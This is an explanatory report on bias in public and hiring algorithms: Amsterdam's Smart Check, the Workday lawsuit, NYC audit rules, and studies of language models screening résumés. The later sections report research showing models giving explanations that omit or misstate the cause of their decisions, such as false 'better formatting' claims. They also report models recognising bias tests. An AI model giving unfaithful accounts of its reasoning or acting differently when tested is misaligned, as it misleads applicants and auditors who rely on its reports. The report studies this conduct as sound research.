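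Chance may also have contributed. Suppose the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Women would have been 22% more likely to get a wrong flag. But if the model's true error rates for men and women were the same, a gap at least this large would occur about 15% of the time. A longer pilot could have shown whether the gap was due to chance, but it would have put more people through unnecessary investigations.

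The published figures also have weaknesses. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so the city ran the reporters' tests itself and gave them the totals. It could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report. The reporters found no sign of manipulation, and the differences did not change their main conclusions.

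### The case against building it at all

The Participation Council, an advisory group of 15 that included benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed Smart Check before anyone knew how it would perform. After the city presented its plan in 2021, the council persuaded officials to use fewer variables and leave out age, but then stopped cooperating. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. It called the algorithm disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

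The arithmetic partly supports this argument. If 3% of applications are fraudulent and a screening process flags 7%, then even if it catches every fraudulent application, four in seven of those it flags are not fraudulent. But Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, which can leave people with debts later. Whether it was proportionate therefore depends on whether finding such mistakes requires an investigator with the power to visit people's homes. A caseworker could perhaps resolve many of them by phone.

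De Zwart objected on more basic grounds, doubting that a city may legitimately use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. He thought Smart Check's problems could not be fixed. He also asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A mistake by such a system might mean an unnecessary letter, but it would not put an innocent person under investigation.

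Supporters of Smart Check could answer that caseworkers also judge people by past experience, and do so less consistently. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the project, pointed out that ending it was a decision to return to a biased process. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct.

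This is a good argument for comparing any new system with the people it would replace, but it does little to justify Smart Check. The pilot led to more investigations without finding errors much more reliably, so the city had no clear benefit to weigh against the harm. The result does not show that every such system would fail, but it weakens the assumption that a city can make a doubtful project acceptable by following the recommended procedures. Amsterdam had tested for bias, carried out a human rights assessment and consulted outside experts. But members of the elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, thought the procedures had obscured political questions, such as when the city may profile people and what counts as bias.

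### Back to the caseworkers

Amsterdam has gone back to caseworkers screening applications, although its analysis found that the caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to Amsterdam, said in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city had promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

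The council has continued to ask about discrimination by staff. After an anonymous message about the welfare department, the city set up an independent committee to interview employees and examine documents, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*. When it wrote the letter, the city did not yet know whether there had been racism.

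The Dutch Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as "out of use". The city last edited the entry in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot ended. The entry describes the system's design and still includes the claims that the model treats groups more equally and judges applications better than staff. It does not mention the pilot's results, so readers would not learn from it that the system had failed.

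### What readability contributed

Readability had some benefits before the pilot. The model had only 15 features, so city staff and outsiders could discuss each one. The reporters could also build an imaginary applicant and see how each fact about that person changed the score. This was an improvement on the childcare benefits model, whose scorecard the employees handling claims could not see.

Nobody could have predicted Smart Check's bias just by reading the model. Its curves showed how much an extra address added to a person's score, but not whether migrants or women had more addresses on file, or how often applicants with many addresses had made a mistake. Amsterdam could find the gap between nationalities only by counting right and wrong flags in each group.

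The city's openness mattered more to the outside audit than the form of the model. Amsterdam gave the reporters several versions of the model, its code, and counts of right and wrong flags for eight demographic divisions, before and after reweighting. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, reports that such independent evaluations of public-sector systems in use are still few. The reporters had also been able to test Rotterdam's 500-tree model because that city released it, but they could compare error rates only in Amsterdam, which provided results for each group. The judges could not check SyRI at all, although it may have been the simplest of these systems.

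Smart Check is therefore weak evidence that fairness and interpretability conflict. The city made the model look fair in testing without making it harder to interpret, so it never reached the point where Deepak and colleagues would give up interpretability. A black box trained on the same 3,400 investigations would have had the same doubtful labels and unrepresentative cases. The city found the new bias by checking what happened to real applicants, which it could have done with any model.

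## Mobley v. Workday and the law on hiring software

Amsterdam told outsiders how many flags were right and how many were wrong in each group. People who suspect a private hiring tool of bias usually have to go to court to get such figures, and the applicants suing the software company Workday have struggled to get them even there.

Employers use screening software in two main ways. In one, the employer sets a rule, such as requiring a nursing licence, and the software removes everyone who does not meet it. In the other, the software assesses applicants itself. Workday's Candidate Skills Match, for example, uses AI to identify the skills in a job posting and in an application, then grades the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A recruiter who starts with the "strong" applications may reject an applicant graded "fair" without reading the résumé.

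A job applicant usually cannot find out whether software graded his application. Each employer decides whether to turn on Workday's AI features, and the grade goes to the employer rather than the applicant. A standard rejection email looks the same whether or not a recruiter read the application. Federal discrimination law does not require employers to tell applicants that software graded them.

### A vendor as the employer's agent

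Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer rejected him. His résumé listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, from which software could have inferred his race and approximate age. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes some of the rejections. Mobley applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. the same day. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements, he says, matched those of the contract work he was already doing there.

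In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him rewrite it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

The federal laws Mobley relied on cover employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. In July 2024 Lin agreed that it was not an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for employers. But the laws define "employer" to include an employer's agent. Lin ruled that Workday could be an agent if, as Mobley alleged, its customers had handed over part of the traditional work of hiring by letting the software reject some applicants and recommend others.

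At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. It seemed, then, that nobody would be liable for the discrimination if vendors could not be liable as agents.

Under Lin's ruling, the maker of a spreadsheet program is not an employer's agent if the employer uses the program to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. A vendor therefore faces less legal risk if its software only applies rules that the employer chose. Such rules are also usually easier to explain, but they can still discriminate, and the employer remains liable if they do.

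Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because a vendor can know that its tool disadvantages a group without intending that result. She let the disparate impact claims proceed. She had to assume at this stage that Mobley's factual allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the software discriminates.

### How applicants prove disparate impact

A plaintiff must show a significant disparity between groups, identify the practice at issue and show that it caused the disparity. Mobley only had to make this plausible for his complaint to survive. Lin thought his many rejections, some of them sent in the middle of the night, were enough.

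A long run of rejections would be weak evidence at a trial. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, gives figures that the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness. In 2024 employers received more than 356 million applications through the platform and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had this chance of success, independently of the others, about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would get no offers. One person's applications are not independent, so such runs are probably more common. With so many people applying, some applicants of every race and age must have had such a run.

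To prove the case, the plaintiffs need to compare groups. Suppose a recruiter reads only the applications that the software grades "strong" or "good":

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,200 | 400 |
| Graded "strong" or "good" | 480 | 112 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 28% |

Black applicants' selection rate is 28% / 40% = 70% of white applicants' rate. This is below the 80% in the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for comparing selection rates by race, sex and ethnic group. The software would have had to pass 16 more Black applicants to reach 80%.

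Courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. If race made no difference to the grades, a gap this large would arise less than once in 10,000 times. But if the software passed 12 of a small employer's 30 white applicants and 3 of its 10 Black applicants, the ratio would be 75%, also below the four-fifths threshold, yet passing one more Black applicant would have made the rates equal. A ratio of 85% passes the four-fifths rule, but across a million applications, it would be almost impossible for chance to explain the gap.

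None of these calculations requires any knowledge of how the software works. Title VII, the main federal employment law, lets plaintiffs treat a hiring process as one practice if they cannot separate its parts for analysis. The initial test is therefore the same for a neural network and a points table. To justify a disparity, the employer must show that its practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The plaintiffs can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's needs. The defence is easier in age cases because the employer can rely on any reasonable factor other than age.

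Comparing pass rates pooled across many employers can mislead. Suppose one employer passes half of its 900 white and 100 Black applicants, and another passes a tenth of its 100 white and 900 Black applicants. Each employer passes both groups at the same rate, but together they pass 46% of white applicants and 14% of Black applicants. A sound analysis of Workday's tools therefore has to compare people who applied for the same or similar jobs. To do this, the plaintiffs need the job, the grade, the result and the applicant's group for each application.

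### The age claim becomes a group case

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other people to join the age claim. The federal age discrimination law lets people sue together in a "collective", which each person has to choose to join, whereas a class action can include everyone who fits the description unless they opt out. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described the standard Mobley had to meet as a "low bar". He had to make substantial allegations that the members were in a similar position, but did not yet have to prove them.

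The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Workday argued that the group had no members because its software does not make recommendations. Judge Lin pointed out that the company's website advertised "job recommendations" and that a "low" grade from Candidate Skills Match could count as denying one. She left open whether a "good" or "fair" grade would count too.

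In her definition, Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application without recommending the person. The employer must also have received the result, unless the software rejected the person automatically. The definition excludes people whom the software screened out using only the employer's own criteria.

Workday objected that employers used its features differently and that applicants had different qualifications. Lin thought the applicants still had one important question in common, which was whether the AI put people over 40 at a disadvantage. She saw the injury as having to compete on unequal terms, so an applicant could ask the court to stop the practice without showing that they would have got a job. Their qualifications might matter later if they asked for damages.

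The company also warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the relevant period, so the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. In July 2025 she extended the group to applicants assessed by AI features from HiredScore, which Workday had acquired in 2024. More than 15,000 people eventually joined.

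### Who has to hand over the data

In January 2026, a week before the deadline for requesting a class action, the applicants' lawyers asked for six more months, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026). They said that Workday had produced evidence late or incompletely, forcing them to postpone nearly all their sworn interviews with witnesses.

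On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Workday stores the data, but its standard contract makes each employer the owner (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The applicants could demand the records from employers instead, but some of the employers they approached had told them to ask Workday, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood).

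Beeler also let Workday withhold the data from its own bias tests. The company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the tests. The applicants argued that Workday had given up this protection by advertising its testing. Beeler disagreed because the company had disclosed only that it ran tests. In a statement quoted by The American Bazaar, Workday said that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. Under the ruling, it can keep saying this publicly without showing the applicants the results.

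The vendor's comparison between groups is confidential, and the applicants have had to collect records from hundreds of employers to make their own. This secrecy is a serious obstacle to putting fairness first in hiring, and the ruling may make it more common. Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises businesses, recommend that companies put lawyers in charge of bias testing to protect it from disclosure.

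The applicants did win access to reports Workday had prepared for the government about the make-up of its workforce. Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff, so Beeler thought the reports might show what the company knew about possible disparities.

### The rulings of 2026

Lin ruled in March that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, according to HR Dive. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal the ruling immediately.

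On 22 June Lin also refused to dismiss claims under California's discrimination law. Workday had argued that the applicants had not shown enough connection to the state. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Lin considered it enough that Workday allegedly designed and ran its screening tools from its California headquarters. She added that Workday could be directly liable under state law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were liable.

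Lin also allowed a disability claim by another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, to continue. Hughes has asthma and has survived cancer, according to HR Dive. She alleges that hiring software can infer illness from medical leave or from patterns in a work history that suggest treatment and recovery. Selection rates may not help her much, because employers seldom know which applicants have had cancer. She may need to find out how the software treats an employment gap, by examining the model or by submitting pairs of résumés that differ only in the gap. Her claim is therefore one of the few parts of the case where how the model works could matter from the start.

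The June ruling partly favoured Workday. Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and an argument that the company was liable as a direct employer because it used its tools on its own applicants. The plaintiffs had added both without her authorisation.

### Workday's case against a group lawsuit

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday filed its opposition on 10 November, along with a request to break up the existing age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. They concern three features:

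- Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting.
- Spotlight measures how well an application fits an open position.
- Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters.

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says the proposed classes would include millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years. Two companies built the features using different data, and each customer decides whether to use them and how to configure them. Recruiters and managers then choose whom to reject, so Workday argues a court would have to consider its role job by job.

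Some of this is persuasive, since a finding that Spotlight disadvantages women would not show that Candidate Skills Match does, and a low grade harms nobody if the recruiter ignores it. But these points might justify a separate group for each feature rather than no group. Employers' discretion also does not rule out a common effect, because a recruiter who can reject anyone may still tend to read the highest-graded applications first.

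Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI assessed the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people in the age collective. This may be true, but applicants who never see a grade have no evidence of their own to offer. The data the plaintiffs obtained does not include age, so their expert did not analyse it. In 2025 Lin suggested that graduation years and work experience could often stand in for age.

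The company compared outcomes at nearly 600 employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations. Only 112 had turned on one of the features, but people reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had done so. An applicant can therefore infer little from a rejection about whether the employer used the features. The comparison is poor evidence that the features have no effect, because people presumably joined the lawsuit after being rejected or ignored. A fair test would also include applicants who succeeded.

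Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members will have to sue individually (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Few people could afford a statistical study of a hiring system to dispute one rejection.

### The federal retreat

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination laws, could take on much of this work. It can demand an employer's applicant records during an investigation, before anyone has sued, and it supported Mobley earlier in the case. But in April 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. The order describes disparate impact liability as pressure on employers to balance their workforces by race. That September the EEOC told its staff to close the disparate impact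 complaints they were still investigating.

The order could not abolish disparate impact claims, because Congress wrote them into Title VII in 1991. Applicants can still sue and win, but in practice private plaintiffs now have to find and pay for the evidence themselves, which makes the disputes over data in the Workday case more important. Some states have instead tightened their rules. According to Mills, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 2026.

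### New York City's published audits

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, is meant to make the figures public before anyone has to sue. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it each year and publish a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

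The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, as in the four-fifths calculation. If the tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, including combinations of them, but not age or disability. The 15,000 people in the Workday collective would therefore have learned nothing about their claim from an audit. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 50% and continue to use the tool, although this would give possible plaintiffs useful evidence.

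Many employers may avoid publishing anything because the law applies only to tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement. The city defines these terms narrowly, so an employer that says its recruiters give other factors more weight than the tool's output can decide that it does not need an audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers' websites and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because outsiders do not know which employers use a covered tool.

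New York's state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. The city also relied mainly on complaints, which are a poor way to find violations when candidates don't know an employer used a tool. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills, but they deter few employers if the city rarely finds a violation.

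### The Eightfold suit over access to scores

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, another hiring software company, in California in January 2026. They allege that the company gathered information about applicants and scored them from 0 to 5 on how likely they were to succeed in a job. They argue that these scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that also covers background checks for employment.

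If Kistler and Bhaumik are right, an employer would have to tell applicants about the report and get their permission before obtaining it. The employer would also have to give applicants a copy before rejecting them because of the report, so that they could dispute mistakes with the company that produced it. Kistler and Bhaumik do not have to prove that Eightfold's software treats any group worse, because applicants could have these rights even if the software were fair.

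Whether the law applies depends largely on where the information came from and on Eightfold's role. The law was written for companies that assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. The plaintiffs say that Eightfold drew on sources beyond the application, including social media profiles. Eightfold denies collecting data from social media and says it uses information that applicants share or its customers provide. On that account, a court might see the software as a tool that employers use to assess their own records. In 2024 the federal consumer finance regulator advised that the law could cover such scores, but it withdrew that advice in May 2025.

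An applicant who learned that she had scored 2 out of 5 would not necessarily know why. She might be able to correct a missing qualification, but not to show that the model gave qualifications too little weight. Her score would, however, prove that the software had assessed her, and Workday says most people in the age collective lack that evidence.

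## Language models that screen résumés

An applicant who wins the right to see her score may also want to know the reasons for it. COMPAS gave Loomis none, but a language model can write fluent, specific reasons for every applicant in seconds. An employer can give the model a job description and a résumé, ask in plain English whether to interview the person, and receive an answer with a paragraph of justification. The justification is useful only if it describes what produced the decision.

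A language model's explanation of its decision about a résumé may not reflect how it reached that decision. The model writes its output piece by piece, calculating each piece from all the earlier text with billions of learned numbers, and nobody can follow the calculation. It often writes out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. The answer depends partly on that reasoning, but it can also depend on anything else in the résumé, including the name, even if the reasoning doesn't mention it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) says that a model's account of its own decision is unlikely to reflect genuine introspection and can change from one run to the next.

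*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two ways an explanation can fail, both of which have occurred in résumé screening. For example, a model might prefer a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man for a nursing job and mention only her problem-solving skills. The explanation is incomplete if her age or sex also influenced the choice, and unsound if her problem-solving skills had no influence.

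### Bias that returned with realistic details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave each of 111 real résumés from information technology workers names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white man or woman. They changed nothing else, so any difference in interview rates had to come from the names and pronouns.

Every prompt also told the model not to discriminate. The researchers tried four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of principles. One expressly forbade both favouring and harming historically disadvantaged groups. When the prompt contained little more than the résumé and the instruction, the gaps between groups were about 2 percentage points or less. Earlier studies had found the same and concluded that such instructions work.

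The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Details from Meta raised the gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gap, averaged over the four instructions, was 12 points.

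Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The gaps remained about as large when the researchers deleted the passages on Meta's page that praised diversity and might have explained them. They also appeared with text from General Motors and Palantir. An employer who tested the bare prompt and then added a company description would not have known that the result no longer held.

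### Reasons that leave out the cause

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but found no justification that mentioned race or gender. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it accepted Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision on 63 résumés changed with the name and pronouns, and none of the reasoning mentioned their effect.

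One résumé described about 20 years of technical work in the military, an electrical engineering degree and supervisory experience. The candidate got an interview when the name was Tamika Williams, with the explanation that her skills were "transferable" and her experience made up for some problems with the résumé's format. The same candidate was turned down when the name was Todd Baker, and the explanation cited his military background and the résumé's format. Either explanation would seem reasonable on its own, and an applicant would receive only one.

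*Thought Branches* (2025) re-analysed this hiring task and found evidence that the models' written reasoning did affect their decisions. For each of eight résumés, it sorted the sentences in the reasoning into 16 kinds. Some, such as the remark that a candidate was overqualified, made rejection much more likely. On average, differences in which of these neutral-sounding sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the gap in decisions between Black women and white men, although the link was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. The candidate's name seems to have changed which considerations the models wrote down, and those then changed the decision. A reader would have to compare many pairs of explanations to detect this.

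Karvonen and Marks decided in advance which traits to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search. In their method, one language model reads 30 applications and suggests traits that might matter, then writes two versions of many applications, one with the trait and one without. The model under test decides on both. Let *D*⁺ be the pairs in which it accepts only the version with the trait, and *D*⁻ the pairs in which it accepts only the version without. The trait is an "unverbalised bias" if it meets two conditions:

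- *D*⁺ and *D*⁻ differ in size by more than chance would explain, after a correction for the number of traits tested.
- The model's reasoning cites the trait as a justification in no more than 30% of the pairs in *D*⁺ and *D*⁻ together.

The test excludes pairs that received the same decision on both versions, because they provide no evidence that the trait mattered. "Bias" here means only that the trait has a systematic effect on decisions. The test does not establish that the effect is unfair, since a legitimate criterion that the reasoning omitted would also count as bias.

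The researchers applied this test to seven models and three tasks: hiring, loans and university admissions. In one loan case, they added a sentence about the applicant's religion and left the finances unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, giving the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as the reason, and approved the other on the ground that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a difference of about 93 approvals. Its explanations mentioned religion in 12.4% of the cases where the two decisions differed.

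The method found unverbalised hiring preferences for women in five of the seven models and for people with Black-sounding names or affiliations in five. QwQ-32B's acceptance rate was 4 percentage points higher for applicants who knew Spanish, although the job did not require it. Few people designing a bias test by hand would think to test for this. Two models also favoured loan applications written in a formal tone.

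Grok 4.1 Fast had the fewest unverbalised biases, partly because its answers mentioned demographic traits so often. One racial trait appeared in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. But the method counts a trait as cited even when the answer dismisses it as irrelevant, as one Grok answer did with a loan applicant's heritage. A model that often mentions race can therefore do well on this test even if race changes its decisions.

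Some evidence supports models' explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour, and that for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is compatible with the hiring results. If a name changes 4 decisions in 100, an explanation that correctly describes the role of qualifications will still help predict most of the other 96, but an auditor looking for discrimination is interested in the 4 that the name changed.

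A model's reasoning can even omit the main factor in its decision. *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary experiment, trained a small model to decide on loans by a single trait, for example by approving all Canadians. The model learned to do this, but its reasoning rarely mentioned nationality.

### Which groups the models favour

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared models of different ages. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of applicants for each, identical except that one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. Fourteen models each judged all 24,024 pairs. These are some of the results:

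| Model | Released | Accepted only the white name | Accepted only the Black name | Gap in acceptance rates | Pairs decided differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | 2.12 points for white names | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01 points for Black names | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | None detected | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | None detected | 7.4% |
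| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | 1.60 points for Black names | 5.9% |

The gap is the difference between the two counts divided by 24,024. GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for white names was somewhat larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier experiment found among human recruiters at 108 large American firms. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four had no clear gap, although two of the nine results could be due to chance given how many models the researchers tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

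Other studies have similar findings. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites Rozado's test of 22 models and 70 professions, in which nearly all the models preferred women. Gao and colleagues suspect the cause is alignment training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and avoid offensive output. Wang, Shen and Thaler also blame alignment in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), which examines 29 models and 177 occupations. There is less evidence that older models favoured white applicants, since Gao and colleagues tested only one model from 2023.

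As the last column of the table shows, GPT-oss-120b accepted one applicant and rejected an identical one with a different name in more than one pair in nine, even though it treated Black and white names almost equally overall. Some of these reversals may be random variation between runs. Because the reversals cancel out across groups, a regulator comparing selection rates would find nothing wrong, but a rejected applicant could fairly call the decision arbitrary.

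### Why the studies find gaps of different sizes

Karvonen and Marks found a gap of 12 points, Arcuschin and colleagues found 3 to 5 points in hiring, and Gao and colleagues found 0 to 3 points in their racial comparison, but these figures measure different things. The 12 points is the largest gap among many combinations of model and prompt. The 0 to 3 points are averages over thousands of jobs with one fixed prompt, which gave the company's name but didn't describe its culture.

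How selective the model is probably matters too. In Karvonen and Marks's bare test, the four open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates. If a model accepts 95% of applicants from two groups of equal size, the gap between the groups' acceptance rates cannot be more than 10 points, and it will usually be far smaller because few people are close to being rejected. With Meta's details added, the models accepted between 40% and 83%, so a candidate's name could affect many more decisions. The models may therefore have had some bias that the bare test did not reveal.

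Arcuschin and colleagues attribute their smaller effects partly to their models reasoning before answering. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues switched reasoning off and found even smaller gaps. Arcuschin and colleagues also describe their figures as lower bounds, since their strict test discards borderline results. But reporting only the effects that pass such a test tends to overstate their size.

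The newest models may be less biased, or better at detecting a test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction. In hiring, the difference in shortlisting between Black and white names was 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. List order had at least as much effect as any name, with candidates listed first gaining about a tenth of a place in the ranking.

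When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models one application under four names and asked what the request was for, 89% of the responses described it as a test of fairness or bias. The models also ranked the four candidates equal every time, but they did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are weak evidence of how the models treat race. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, only 2% of the responses mentioned a test unprompted, and there was still no significant gap. This is good evidence about short prompts with reasoning switched off, but it does not address the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found only after adding company details.

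These studies all compare identical applicants, but discrimination law usually starts with the selection rates of real ones. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, with names and other personal details removed. GPT-4o gave a passing score to 76.6% of Asian candidates, 68.5% of white candidates, 65.9% of Black candidates and 59.3% of Native American candidates. The lowest rate was 77% of the highest, which is below the four-fifths threshold. Paired tests cannot detect this kind of disparate impact, because a model can favour Black applicants in those tests and still pass a smaller share of them if the qualifications it rewards are less common on their résumés.

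The researchers work for Eightfold, which applicants are suing over access to their scores, and they conclude that Eightfold's model is fairer and more accurate than the language models they tested. Eightfold's model ranked a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one 85% of the time, against 77% for the best language model, and its lowest selection rate for any racial group was 96% of the highest. But candidates counted as successful if an employer invited them to an on-site interview, made them an offer or hired them. If recruiters could see Eightfold's score when they made those choices, the comparison partly measured how closely recruiters followed the score.

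### Whether the screeners pick qualified candidates

Equal treatment is of little use if the screener cannot recognise a good applicant. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of résumés with a known right answer, so they did not have to rely on past hiring decisions. They started with a résumé that met every requirement of a real job advertisement, then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. A valid screener should choose the candidate who has all of the other's qualifications and more, and decline to choose when the two are equally qualified.

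The table gives the share of unequal pairs in which a model chose the better candidate. The ranges are for résumés written by two different language models.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

Most models' errors were refusals to choose, and a well-designed system would send those pairs of résumés to a human. Accuracy averaged about 9 points lower on real résumés from an online forum. Comparisons between applicants with nearly the same qualifications matter most, because a popular job attracts many such applicants.

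Models did worse on pairs of equally qualified candidates. When the résumés contained demographic information, most models picked a winner in over 10% of these pairs, and some justified the choice with a false claim, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was alike. These explanations were unsound in the terms of the nursing example, whereas those for Tamika Williams and Todd Baker were incomplete. When forced to choose, several models picked white men least often, though GPT-5 picked each group at nearly equal rates. Castleman and colleagues treat validity and fairness as separate properties because a model can have either without the other.

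Newer models still have these problems. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four recent open models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. One of them, MiniMax-M3, gave a software engineer's résumé an average score of 72 out of 100, which fell to 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications. When asked for a yes or no, the model shortlisted both versions every time, so an employer using only those answers would not have learned that anything was missing. The cut-off score that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73, so an employer cannot assume that one model's cut-off will work for another.

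When the models compared two résumés, all four chose the stronger one more often if it came second. Two of them picked the weaker résumé more than half the time when the stronger one came first. Vohra and Ravikiran had found the opposite, an advantage for candidates listed first, so an employer can't correct for order with a general rule. The simplest safeguard is to run each comparison in both orders and send any pair with conflicting results to a person.

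Roy and colleagues found no overall effect of surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes, but individual scores could still differ sharply. GPT-OSS-120B scored the same résumé, which was missing two requirements, 55 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". Other pairs differed in the opposite direction.

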